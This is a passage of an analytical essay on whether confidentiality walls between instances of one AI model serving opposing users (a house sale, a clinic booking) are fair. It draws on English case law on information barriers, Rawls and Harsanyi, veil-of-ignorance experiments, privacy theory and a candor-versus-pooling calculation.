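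KPMG put up an information barrier. It chose staff who said they had no confidential knowledge of the prince's affairs, gave them separate computer servers and a locked-off room in another building, and deleted its electronic files on him. Its solicitors contacted 146 people who had worked for the prince, and all confirmed they had not discussed his secrets outside the team. The solicitors could not trace 23 others. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) quotes a description of KPMG as "very experienced in the erection and operation of information barriers", but the Lords still ordered the firm to stop the work.

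The prince was a former client, and a former client may insist that his old advisers not expose his secrets to any real and avoidable risk, however slight. The firm has to prove that the barrier works. Lord Millett started from the assumption that "unless special measures are taken, information moves within a firm." With so many people moving between projects, KPMG could not show that nothing would leak. Lord Millett also thought that an effective barrier had to be an established part of how a firm is organized, not something set up for a single case.

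Three months later, a judge softened that last point in *Young v Robson Rhodes* (published on BAILII). The accounting firm Robson Rhodes had been helping investors sue another accounting firm, and now wanted to merge with it. The judge said the crucial question was "will the barriers work?" If they did, it would not matter when the firm had built them. He allowed the merger, but until the lawsuits ended, three people who knew the investors' secrets could not work in the same building as anyone involved on the other side or have any professional contact with them, though they could still meet at a Christmas party. He also refused to make the investors describe how a leak might happen, because nobody can predict how mistakes will be made.

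By these standards the wall between Ana and Ben is excellent. Instances do not move between projects or talk informally with each other, and each receives only what the company's software gives it. The company would still have to show that a software fault could not mix up two users' memories, and Ben should not have to work out how such a fault could occur.

All of this concerns former clients, but Ana and Ben are both using the model now. In a passage Mondaq quotes, Lord Millett applied a different rule to current clients. One partner may not act for a client while another partner acts for someone with the opposite interest, unless both clients consent. He said this rule has "nothing to do with the confidentiality of client information". The rule is based on the conflict of interest itself, so even a barrier that let no information through would not satisfy it. He accepted that judges can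 sometimes infer consent. For example, companies audited by a large accountancy firm count as having agreed to it auditing their competitors, because everybody knows that such firms do this.

### What a bank is taken to know

Financial regulators are more accepting of barriers. One department of a bank may be advising on a secret takeover while another trades shares in a company involved. If the law assumed that each department knew what the other knew, an innocent trade could look like insider dealing.

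Under Rule 10b5-1 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a firm can defend a trade by showing that the individual who decided on it was unaware of the inside information and that the firm had reasonable policies to prevent its staff from trading on such information. Those policies may include barriers that stop traders from learning it. The handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority lets a firm with a barrier withhold information held on one side from clients on the other. Under some of the authority's rules that depend on what a firm knows, the firm does not count as acting with knowledge that its barrier kept from the staff involved. The firm must take reasonable steps to keep the barrier effective and properly monitored.

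So the company might "know" Ben's limit for one legal purpose and not for another. Mondaq's *Important authority on corporate attribution* draws a similar lesson from a British tribunal's decision about a bank's integrity: whether an employee's state of mind counts as the firm's depends on the particular rule and its purpose. A rule against insider dealing is meant to stop people from using secrets, and a barrier achieves that if it keeps the secret from the trader. The duty of loyalty is also meant to stop an adviser from working for both sides of a quarrel, which a barrier does much less to prevent.

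The cases and the financial rules look for several things, which Ana and Ben's arrangement meets to different degrees:

| What the law looks for | How much it matters | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody advising one side holds the other side's secrets | Essential to any barrier | Met, since neither instance has the other's figure |
| The firm can show that the barrier works | Essential, and the firm has to prove it | Depends on the company's tests and records |
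| The firm built the barrier before the conflict arose | Helpful, but a later one can suffice | Met |
| Both current clients knew of the double role and accepted it | Essential where their interests are opposed | Doubtful |

### One adviser, two partners or two strangers

These rules apply to agents and professional advisers, and it is uncertain whether an AI company is either. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent. The company may be Ana's agent, or it may only have sold her a tool. A bookshop can sell the same manual on haggling to both sides of a sale without betraying either. But an instance that knows Ana's lowest price and drafts her replies to Ben does more than a manual, and if it also sends and accepts offers in her name, the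 comparison becomes very weak. The law of advisers is therefore most useful here as a guide to what would be fair.

If the instances are like two independent advisers, there is no conflict, because each has its own client and its own information. In the negotiations that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran, two instances of the same model would readily mislead each other on behalf of their own sides, much as strangers might.

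But strangers are harder to predict than two instances of the same model. Suppose the model usually tells buyers to open at 10% below their limit. Ana could discover this by starting a few new conversations and pretending to be a buyer. When Ben offers £288,000, she divides by 0.9 and infers that his limit is £320,000. No information has crossed the wall, but she has learned his secret by practising with a copy of his adviser. A real model's advice would vary more than this, and Ben might not follow it, but two human advisers from different firms would seldom give each other's clients this opportunity. The two instances also change together, so if the company retrained the model to prefer quick sales, both advisers would be more inclined to recommend settling.

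Perhaps, then, there is one adviser with two clients. The same weights produce both sets of advice, and the instance that works hard for Ana would have worked just as hard for Ben if it had received his conversation instead. This may be true even though no single mind ever holds both clients' secrets. Suppose a solicitor advises Ben in the morning, forgets everything about him at noon, and advises Ana in the afternoon. She needs no internal barrier because she cannot leak anything, but many people would still say that she was acting for both sides and should have told them so. Her forgetting protects the clients' secrets, but Lord Millett's rule about current clients does not depend on whether secrets are at risk.

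The comparison with two partners in one firm seems closest. Like a firm, the company makes the rules for both advisers, takes payment from both clients and answers for the work. Gorman and Scott were different people too, yet the Lords treated their firm as one adviser with two duties. One difference is that Scott could have asked Gorman about Bromage, while Ana's instance has nobody to ask. Another is that information moves between instances only along routes the company has built, whereas Lord Millett assumed that it moves within a firm unless somebody stops it. These differences show that the company has a very good barrier, but it is still one company.

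### What consent adds

If this is right, the company needs Ana's and Ben's agreement as well as the wall before it is entitled to serve them against each other. It could seek that agreement fairly easily by telling every user at the start, in plain words, that the model may also be advising the person they are dealing with and that it carries no information from one to the other. Because everybody would get the same notice, it would reveal nothing about Ben, unlike a warning that went only to users with a suspected conflict. Ana could then use a different company's model if the arrangement bothered her.

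A notice deep in the terms of service would be worth much less. The Lords would not let Hilton's solicitors rely on an agreement he had never really made, and a company that excuses itself in a document nobody reads is doing something similar. Even real consent is sometimes not enough. CMS's *Potential pitfalls in acting for both sides* explains that the solicitors' rules that applied to Hilton's purchase did not let clients waive such a conflict. Those rules protected people making what may be the largest purchase of their lives, and the stakes are the same when an AI advises both sides of a house sale.

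The law does not treat all self-imposed limits alike, which matters for the bootstrapping objection. Hilton's solicitors and Kelly's agents both put themselves in a position where they could not tell a client something important, but only the solicitors were held liable. This supports the more modest version of the objection's fourth premise, namely that a chosen limit can justify what follows from it if the choice was justified. The cases also supply a justification that does not depend on the wall's benefits, since a person who knowingly accepts a limit has less reason to complain about it later.

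Dora used the model, so she could at least have read such a notice before she described her cough. A patient who phoned the clinic for the same appointment has never dealt with the company or agreed to anything.

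## Veils of ignorance and other ignorance chosen for fairness

Most people affected by a confidentiality wall never negotiate its rules with the company. Philosophers often approach this kind of problem by asking what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing how the rules would affect them. This lack of knowledge makes the choice fairer, so one might try to defend confidentiality walls in the same way.

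### Harsanyi's veil and Rawls's

The economist John Harsanyi described an early version in 1953. He suggested that to judge a distribution of income impartially, one should ask which distribution one would choose with an equal chance of ending up in anybody's position. Someone who chose this way would pick the arrangement with the highest average,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $U_i$ is how well person $i$ fares.

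The philosopher John Rawls gave the veil its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (2023) summarizes the idea, the people choosing know nothing about their own or anyone else's social status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education or psychology. Unlike Harsanyi, Rawls did not let them assume they were equally likely to occupy each position. He thought that people who did not know their chances and had to live with the result would make the worst position as good as possible, a rule called maximin because it maximizes the minimum.

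Suppose one arrangement gives three people 10, 10 and 1, and another gives them 6, 6 and 4. Harsanyi would choose the first because its average is higher, at 7 against about 5.3. Under maximin the second is better, because its worst-off person gets 4 instead of 1.

Rawls's theory includes more than maximin. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes his two principles, which require equal basic liberties and allow inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all and give the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. He meant these principles for the main institutions of a society, and scholars disagree about whether those include private companies. Applying maximin to an AI company's memory settings is therefore questionable, but it is still a useful way to check whether a conclusion depends on how cautious the choosers are.

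### Why a walled instance is not behind a veil

Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, the chooser can't favor herself because she doesn't know who she is. The wall doesn't prevent partiality in this way. It keeps Ben's limit from Ana's instance, but the instance still knows that it serves Ana and can push for a higher price on her behalf.

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, describes two ways a rule can suppress self-interest by creating uncertainty. It can keep the decision-maker from knowing who she is, as in Rawls's thought experiment, or from knowing who will gain from her decision. Real laws mostly do the second. A stock market regulator, for example, may have to put her investments in a blind trust, whose managers don't tell her what it holds, so that she can't tell which of her decisions would make her richer. The wall between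 Ana and Ben does neither, since Ana's instance knows that it works for the seller and that sellers like high prices.

To put an instance behind a real veil, the company would have to tell it more about the sale and less about its own role. An instance that knew both limits, but had to recommend a price before learning whether its principal was the buyer or the seller, would have good reason to pick a price that both could accept. If it wanted to avoid a bad result for its principal, it would pick the midpoint, £310,000. Likewise, an instance that knew both patients' symptoms, but not which patient it was booking for, would give the appointment to Dora. The wall does almost the reverse, because it removes the facts that a chooser behind a veil would need and still lets the instance know which party it represents, which such a chooser must not know.

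Walled instances are more like the separation of powers, which Vermeule contrasts with veil rules. James Madison, a framer of the US Constitution, thought giving everyone the same interests was unworkable. He preferred to leave officials' ambitions in place and have rival officials check one another. Ana's instance and Ben's check each other in roughly this way. If this is a good arrangement, it is because people need an advocate, not because the instances are ignorant.

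### Choosing without knowing whether one is Ana or Ben

The parallel with the veil may work better for the choice of whether to have walls at all. Suppose two people have to choose between walls and pooling before they find out which of them will be Ana and which will be Ben.

The answer depends on how well each system works, so some invented figures may help. Let walled bargaining end in a sale nine times in ten, with the two sides splitting the £20,000 gain equally on average. Pooling, if both sides give honest figures, always ends in a sale, and the instances recommend an equal split. Each person can then expect

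$$0.9 \times £10{,}000 = £9{,}000 \quad\text{with walls, and}\quad 1 \times £10{,}000 = £10{,}000 \quad\text{with pooling.}$$

Harsanyi's chooser would take the extra £1,000. So would Rawls's, because the worse-off person also expects £10,000 with pooling and only £9,000 with walls.

How much pooling adds depends on how often walled bargaining fails. At the lowest success rate that Miceli-Barone and colleagues found, 97.5%, walled bargaining would be worth £9,750 to each side, and pooling would add only £250. But their agents knew that a deal was possible, so a failure rate of one in ten may be more realistic for house sales.

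Individual sales may also be very unequal even when the split is equal on average. Suppose that when a walled sale goes through, each person is equally likely to get £18,000 or £2,000. The expected gain is still £9,000. Economists often represent a dislike of risk by valuing money at its square root, and a person with those preferences would accept £6,480 for certain instead of this gamble. Those preferences are probably too cautious for someone who can afford a house, but any dislike of risk adds to the case for pooling.

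This assumes that people keep telling the model the truth. If pooling led them to conceal their limits, and more than one pooled sale in ten fell through as a result, the walls would be better.

Carl and Dora's case doesn't involve bargaining, and the answer from behind the veil is clearer. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient would want the appointment to go to whoever needed it more, which was Dora. They would therefore reject a wall that gives the appointment to whoever clicks first, again provided that patients would describe their symptoms honestly without the wall.

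So far only people who use the model have been behind the veil. Suppose there is also a second house sale, in which Greg uses the model to sell to Fay, who has no AI adviser. With walls, Greg gets £16,000 of a £20,000 gain and Fay gets £4,000. If the company pools what all its users disclose, Greg's instance can learn from other buyers how far people in Fay's position usually stretch. Greg then gets £17,000 and Fay £3,000:

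| | Ana | Ben | Greg | Fay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | £9,000 | £9,000 | £16,000 | £4,000 | £9,500 |
| Pooling | £10,000 | £10,000 | £17,000 | £3,000 | £10,000 |

Pooling still gives the higher average, because Greg gains exactly what Fay loses. Maximin now favors the walls, since Fay is the worst off either way and does better with them. Harsanyi might agree with Rawls here too, because he averaged well-being, not pounds. Pooling gives three people £1,000 each and takes £1,000 from Fay, so average well-being falls if a pound matters more than three times as much to her as to each of the others. That is possible if she has no adviser because she is poor.

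The company could avoid the problem by pooling only between two users who are dealing with each other. Fay would keep her £4,000, and both theories would favor pooling again. But a company that asks only what its customers would agree to leaves Fay out from the start, so it would be unlikely to think of this design.

### What people choose in experiments

Psychologists have tested how reasoning in this way affects ordinary people's moral judgments. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, began with a well-known dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would selfishly want. Pushing gave them a five-in-six chance of living, and not pushing gave them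 a one-in-six chance. These participants then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, in which they were none of the six, and were more likely to approve of pushing than participants who had skipped the exercise.

The researchers found similar effects in a medical dilemma, a dilemma about self-driving cars and a real choice between charities. Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) describes the charity choice, in which $200 could cure two people in India or one in the United States. Someone behind the veil would have a two in three chance of being cured if the money went to the Indian charity, and a one in three chance if it went to the American one.

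To test whether any exercise with probabilities would have had the same effect, Huang and colleagues ran a version with 735 people in which a self-driving car could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. One group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, as they would if they were equally likely to be any of the ten people. The other group imagined a nine in ten chance, which required the same arithmetic and perspective-taking but was not impartial. The first group was more likely to approve of saving the nine pedestrians.

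During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used this method on a case much like Carl and Dora's. A 65-year-old reaches a hospital just before a 25-year-old, and only one ventilator is left. Either patient, if saved, will live to 80. The study had 1,256 participants. Of those who first imagined an equal chance of being either patient, 61% thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger one, compared with 53% of the others. The difference was largest among participants aged 60 or over, where acceptance rose from a third without the exercise to 62% with it. Reasoning from behind the veil seems to have made them less inclined to favor a rule that suited people their own age.

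In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their findings support consequentialist approaches to ethics. *Moral Decision Making* (2021) relays the objection that participants in their experiments had to answer selfishly and knew their exact odds, so they faced a calculable risk instead of real uncertainty. This put them behind Harsanyi's veil rather than Rawls's. Also, in the footbridge case, someone dies under either option, so maximin can't choose between them. The experiments show that impartial reasoning can change people's judgments, but they are weak evidence about which theory is right.

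In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) gave people a choice on which the two theories disagree. Each participant joined a group of four who earned money by harvesting trees, some in dense fields and some in sparse ones. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. It could either harvest as many trees as possible, which meant helping people who already had good fields, or help those who were worst off. Some participants chose before they knew which field they would get, and the rest chose afterwards. The other three players were bots, though most participants believed they were human.

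The researchers ran five studies with 2,508 people in total. The table shows how many times higher the odds of choosing to help the worst off were for people behind the veil:

| Study | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| Real-time game with an avatar | 891 | 2.2 |
| Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| Principles labeled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect |

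The first figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), and the two large studies are a better guide. In the last study, participants saw charts of what each principle would do but no description in words. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need such a description to start thinking morally about the choice. If so, how a company explains its walls could affect whether people behind a veil would accept them.

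After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the larger repeat, 66% of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the worst off kept that principle even though they now stood to lose by it, compared with 30% of those who had known their position when they first chose it. Among people who had chosen to maximize the harvest, about 30% kept that principle once it stopped benefiting them, whether or not they had first chosen from behind the veil.

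Rawls and Harsanyi both derived their rules from what a self-interested person would choose under uncertainty. The participants seem to have reasoned differently. In the first study, whether people behind the veil mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for about 51% of the variation in those choices, and their attitude to risk accounted for less than 7%. Even people who knew they were playing with bots tended to help the worst-off player, so they may partly have been following a habit.

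These results suggest that many people behind a veil would worry about Fay. They don't show what people would think of walls, because everyone in the game shared one assistant and nobody had their own adviser. The further tests that Weidinger and colleagues recommend include one of an AI that seems to be "owned" by one of the parties, which would be much closer to Ana's instance. The team also told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that it would like to see whether the results hold in other regions and for other uses of AI. The participants lived in Britain, and they harvested imaginary trees for a bonus of at most £1.50, which is very different from selling a house.

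### Screens, juries and constitutions

Institutions sometimes impose real ignorance to make their decisions fairer. Many orchestras have candidates audition behind a screen so the jury can hear but not see them. In 2000 the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse estimated that a screen increased a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%. This became one of the best-known findings about discrimination, although Goldin and Rouse had noted that some of their estimates were very imprecise and that one persistent effect went the other way. Critics, including the statistician Andrew Gelman, have since argued that the data are too weak to support the 50% figure. Robert MacCoun discusses concerns about blind auditions in a chapter of *Deliberate Ignorance*, a book on why people and institutions choose not to know things, and calls for more research on blinding.

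Even a perfect screen may not make the result fair. UvA Economics and Business' *Bias is not colour blind* (2025) reports research by Hagai Rabinovitch and colleagues, who found that hiding gender and race can increase equality in some settings but reinforce bias in others. Rabinovitch says that "fairness sometimes requires seeing what we are inclined to ignore." For example, if judges in earlier competitions had marked women down unfairly, a jury that relied on those marks without knowing which contestants were women would pass on the bias.

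A screen is justified because it hides something that shouldn't affect the decision. A violinist's sex has nothing to do with how well she plays, but Dora's symptoms are the best reason for giving her the appointment. A screen also applies to every candidate, and the jurors are supposed to be impartial. Ana's instance is more like a juror who knows that one candidate is her own pupil and hears only that candidate play.

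Courts also keep some facts from the people who decide. If jurors hear testimony that the rules of evidence exclude, the judge may tell them to disregard it. In another chapter of the same book, Kornhauser compares such instructions with procedures that prevent people from learning the fact at all. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who received the real treatment. Kornhauser explains that such procedures replaced the instruction to ignore this information largely because people can't fully ignore something by consciously trying to.

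The practice of keeping some evidence from jurors supports keeping Ben's limit from Ana's instance altogether. It doesn't support the instance's partiality, because jurors who have never heard a piece of evidence must still be neutral. Courts also exclude some evidence that would make the verdict more accurate, such as what a defendant told his lawyer in confidence. They do this to protect the conversation, which is a more natural reason for a confidentiality wall than making anyone impartial.

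Unlike jurors, the people who design the walls write a general rule in advance, as legislators do. Vermeule describes several features of the US Constitution that use this timing to limit self-interest. Congress can't pass criminal laws that apply to past acts, so legislators can't look up what their enemies did last year and punish them for it. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next election, so members who vote for a raise can't be sure of receiving it.

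These rules can deprive decision-makers of useful information, and Vermeule argues that they also reduce what the framers called "energy", because people who can't tell how they might benefit have less reason to act. He thinks this helps explain why such rules bind Congress, whose activity the framers feared, more than the president. An adviser behind a real veil could have the same weakness. If Ana's instance didn't know whether it was helping the buyer or the seller, it would have little reason to search for the survey report that might win her another £5,000. The wall avoids this problem because it leaves the instance on her side.

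A company that walls off every conversation in advance can't be rigging Ana and Ben's sale in particular. Vermeule shows the limits of this reassurance with an imaginary law that imposes death on everyone who has previously stolen. The law is general, and the legislators may not know exactly whom it will kill, but those who have never stolen know that they are safe. The company also knows some things about whom its policy will disadvantage. It can foresee that a devoted adviser will attract customers, and that the patient who phones the clinic is not a customer.

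## Privacy and trust as reasons for the walls

A company facing these objections can reply more simply that it built the walls because Ben's finances and Dora's cough are private, and because people tell an adviser very little if they think their words may reach somebody else's adviser. On this account, the instances' partiality is a side effect of the walls. Hospitals similarly hang curtains around beds for privacy, though the curtains also stop patients from seeing the rest of the ward.

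To answer the more modest version of the bootstrapping objection, the company needs a reason for the walls such as privacy or trust. It still has to show that this is its actual reason and that the reason is good enough.

### Would the company build the same wall anyway?

One way to test for independence is to ask whether the designers would still build the same wall if it excused nothing. Everybody would then judge each instance as if it had read every relevant conversation. They would judge Carl's instance, for example, as if it had known about Dora when it took the appointment.

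Companies would surely build most of the walls between conversations even if their AI instances never took sides. Many conversations involve no opponent. A woman who writes to a chatbot about her father's death isn't competing with anyone, so hiding her conversation from other users doesn't excuse any favoritism, but she would be horrified if they could read it. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two privacy failures of this sort. In December 2024 the chatbot provider WotNot accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs. In August 2025 researchers found that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that people had shared by mistake, some of which contained passport numbers and medical records.

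The test concerns the *same* wall because a company can have a good reason for most of a wall and a bad one for the rest. Privacy explains why Ben's words don't reach Ana's instance, but not why a company would refuse to test the walls' effects on invented patients.

Nobody can observe what designers would do in an imaginary world, and designers may have several motives at once. A man may return a lost wallet partly because his girlfriend is watching. It seems enough that he would have returned it for the respectable reason alone. Hellman's account of justified ignorance also depends on whether there is a good reason for not knowing. But even an independent reason can be too weak. If the company separated conversations only to keep its databases tidier, the wall would pass the test, but Dora would still have a complaint.

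### What Ben told his adviser, and why

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, explains what would be wrong with passing on Ben's figure. People often think of private information as information that nobody else has. But Ben has probably told his mortgage broker what he can afford, and perhaps his sister, without losing any privacy. For Nissenbaum, what matters is whether information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which people share it. As Tran and colleagues set out the theory, each movement has five parameters:

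| Parameter | Ben asks for advice | The company pools |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | The most he will pay | The most he will pay |
| Subject | Ben | Ben |
| Sender | Ben | The company |
| Recipient | An instance working for Ben | An instance working for Ana |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which it moves) | In confidence, to help him buy | Without his agreement, to help with Ana's sale |

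Pooling keeps the information and its subject the same but changes everything else. Already having the figure therefore doesn't justify the company in pooling it, just as already having a patient's test results wouldn't justify a doctor in giving them to the patient's employer.

Ben expects confidentiality partly because the company promised it, so the company helped create the norm it now cites. This is awkward for anyone worried about bootstrapping. But people expected discretion from solicitors and doctors long before the company existed, and Ben is using his instance for the same kind of help.

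Tran and colleagues tested how well the theory fits what users think. They asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge 30 short scenarios each, in which an organization received the user's conversations. The scenarios varied in seven respects, including who received the conversations and why. Only consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details made a detectable difference. Participants seemed to react much the same whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company, and whether the purpose was research or advertising.

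This result counts a little against Nissenbaum's theory, since the recipient is one of its five parameters. The researchers suggest that participants may have objected to the sharing no matter who received the data. But none of the scenarios involved sending a conversation to someone the user was bargaining with, and Ben would probably feel differently about Ana receiving his data than about a charitable foundation receiving it.

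### Bentham against the lawyers

The argument from trust is older, and lawyers have worked it out in the most detail. In *Herring v Clobery* (1842), Lord Lyndhurst said the law should protect people's communications with their legal advisers so that these would be "free and unfettered". Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (2026), explain that a lawyer who hears the whole story can give better advice, which helps clients stay within the law and puts unsophisticated people on a more equal footing. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, in *AI loyalty* (2020), similarly argue that the more users trust an AI assistant to put their interests first, the more they will tell it, and the better it can serve them.

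Legal privilege stops a court from forcing a lawyer to reveal what a client said. Confidentiality is the broader duty not to pass it on. A wall between instances is a form of confidentiality, but people defend privilege and confidentiality in much the same way, and both can hurt outsiders. In *Greenough v. Gaskell* (1833), the plaintiffs accused a solicitor of hiding his client's insolvency so that they would issue a promissory note on the client's behalf. The High Court of Chancery refused to order the solicitor to produce his papers.

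Bentham attacked lawyer-client privilege in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). He argued that if clients knew their lawyers would have to testify, an innocent client would have nothing to fear, because the lawyer would have nothing to betray. A guilty client would keep quiet and so get less help "in the way of concerting a false defence", and Bentham saw no harm in that.

Bentham's argument is weak in Ben's case. Honest people can have good reason to keep secrets when they bargain. There is nothing shameful about being able to pay £320,000, but Ben could lose up to £20,000 if Ana finds out that he can. The argument is more troubling in the clinic. If Carl would have hidden his rash to improve his chances of an appointment, Bentham might well ask why anyone should design a system to protect Carl's candor. But some of the patients who would hold back have embarrassing or frightening symptoms,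 and the clinic most needs to hear from them.

Bentham's critics answer that an innocent person often can't tell which facts will look bad, and may hide something that would have cleared him. They add that much legal advice has nothing to do with crime. John Henry Wigmore, the American scholar of evidence, accepted that people abuse privilege. *Legal Professional Privilege* (Grosser-Ljubanovic, 2018) describes how he still defended it because it encourages clients to talk to their lawyers, though he would have allowed it only under four conditions.

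Roth and Wexler report two further defenses of privilege. The first is that privilege deprives the courts of little evidence, because without it clients would not have made the damaging statements. The second accepts that the courts lose evidence, but holds that a person in legal trouble deserves to be able to talk safely to at least one person who is on their side. This second defense treats having a partisan as valuable in itself, but it can still count as independent because it doesn't claim that the partisan's ignorance excuses anything.

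The first defense applies especially well to AI. If Ben would never have typed his limit without a wall, removing the wall gives the company nothing to pool. But the defense depends on how many people would keep quiet without one. Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), thinks that advocates of a new privilege for AI conversations have no evidence about this, and notes that people already disclose sensitive things to services that have no privilege. A criminal defendant named Heppner did this when he asked Claude his legal questions, and in 2026 a federal judge ruled that prosecutors could use what he wrote.

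### Do people say more when they feel safe?

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) is the best-known medical experiment on confidentiality. In this randomized trial, 562 pupils at three California high schools listened to a recording of a visit to a doctor and imagined themselves as the patient. Some heard the doctor promise complete confidentiality, some heard a promise with exceptions, and some heard no mention of confidentiality. Either kind of promise raised the share willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs and mental health from 39% to 46.5%, and the share willing to seek care in future from 53% to 67%. But the exceptions made pupils less willing to return to that doctor, with 62% willing after a conditional promise and 72% after an unconditional one.

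The participants were healthy pupils answering a questionnaire, so the trial measured what they said they would do. A later paper on young patients, *A Matter of Trust* (2024), similarly reports that even a brief conversation about confidentiality appears to make adolescents more willing to raise sensitive topics with mental health staff.

Studies of chatbots give a more mixed picture. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, described a university's mental health chatbot to 768 students. The students' intention to use it as a supplementary source of support averaged 3.28 out of 5 with no special message and 3.66 when the description included a promise to protect their data. Like the school pupils, they were reporting intentions, and nobody confided in the chatbot.

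In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 people held real conversations with chatbots. One chatbot introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would forget everything, and another as a companion that would remember. People felt more comfortable answering questions about loneliness with the stranger (5.98 against 5.54 on a seven-point scale), but only if those questions came in the first of two sessions. There was no significant difference in how honest people said they had been or in how much they wrote.

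Other research suggests that memory can even encourage people to disclose more. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One had talked at length about the death of a parent, and felt understood when the chatbot recalled earlier conversations. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) also saw benefits in a chatbot that remembered them, but feared that companies would use the information for other purposes, so some were selective about what they revealed.

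There is also good evidence that people tell chatbots too much. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews and found that oversharing was common. Letting people edit their answers afterwards did not reliably reduce it, and some added new disclosures. People removed more identifying details when the software pointed these out. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of users considered chatbot conversations sensitive, and on average they doubted that these would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances.

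If people confide in chatbots whatever the privacy rules are, the company has less need for a wall to encourage candor. But the privacy argument for a wall then becomes stronger, because people who disclose things without thinking need more protection. No one in the trial or the chatbot studies was told that their words would inform an adviser working for the other side, though, and this is the change that Ben would care about. Someone who doesn't mind a company storing his conversation may become much more careful if he learns that the seller's adviser will read it.

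### Why free information can do harm

A critic of walls might appeal to a famous theorem. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a lone decision-maker never lowers her expected utility by looking at free information before she acts. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\max_a EU(a\mid x)\right]\;\ge\;\max_a EU(a),$$

where $x$ is what she might learn and $a$ is any act open to her. On the left, she looks first and then picks the best act given what she has seen. On the right, she picks without looking. She can always ignore what she learns and do what she would have done anyway, so on average looking can't leave her worse off.

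Suppose Ana can spend £5,000 repairing her roof before she sells her house. There is a 50% chance that the roof leaks, in which case the repair adds £12,000 to the price. Otherwise it adds nothing. If she repairs the roof without checking it, her expected gain is £1,000. If a friend inspects it first for free, she can pay for the repair only if the roof leaks, and her expected gain rises to £3,500 (half of £7,000).

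By the same reasoning, a company that cared equally about Ana and Ben would seem foolish to refuse a free chance to read both conversations, since at worst it could ignore what it read.

The theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that looking leaves everything else unchanged. Planning to inspect a roof doesn't affect whether it leaks, but Ben may say less, or claim that his limit is £302,000, if he knows where his answer is going. His own instance then advises him badly because it has a false figure, and Ana's gets little useful information. A company that looked in secret could avoid this for a while, but it would have to deceive Ben, and its users would all react at once when they found out.

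How much candor does pooling have to cost before the walls are better? Let $v$ be the value of walled help to a person who speaks freely, and $g$ the extra value from pooling. Let $p$ be the share of people who speak freely with walls and $q$ the share who do so with pooling. If those who hold back gain nothing, the walls win when

$$pv > q(v+g),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{q}{p}<\frac{v}{v+g}.$$

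With the figures from the veil comparison, $v$ is £9,000 and $g$ is £1,000, so the walls do better when $q$ is below $0.9p$. This happens when more than one in ten of the people who would be candid with walls stop being candid under pooling. For example, if 80% of people speak freely with walls, at least 72% must speak freely under pooling for it to do as well.

In the trial with school pupils, 39% were willing to disclose without a promise of confidentiality and 46.5% with one. The ratio is 0.84, slightly below the 0.9 threshold under which walls do better. Using these shares as $q$ and $p$ gives an average of £4,185 with walls and £3,900 with pooling. This is weak evidence for walls, because teenagers answering questions about drugs are a poor guide to house buyers, and with samples of this size the true ratio could easily be above 0.9. But the pupils who heard no promise also heard no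 warning that the doctor would tell anyone, and such a warning would probably have made fewer of them willing to disclose.

The assumption that people who hold back gain nothing favors the walls. Even a guarded user gets some help. If that help is worth $h$, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{q}{p}<\frac{v-h}{v+g-h}.$$

With $h$ at £5,000, this comes to 0.8, so up to a fifth of candid users could stop speaking freely under pooling and it would still do at least as well. But the original formula also overstates the benefit of pooling, because it counts the full £1,000 for everyone who speaks freely, even when the other party has kept quiet. If the extra gain depends on both sides being candid, about 74% of people must speak freely for pooling to do as well, instead of 72%.

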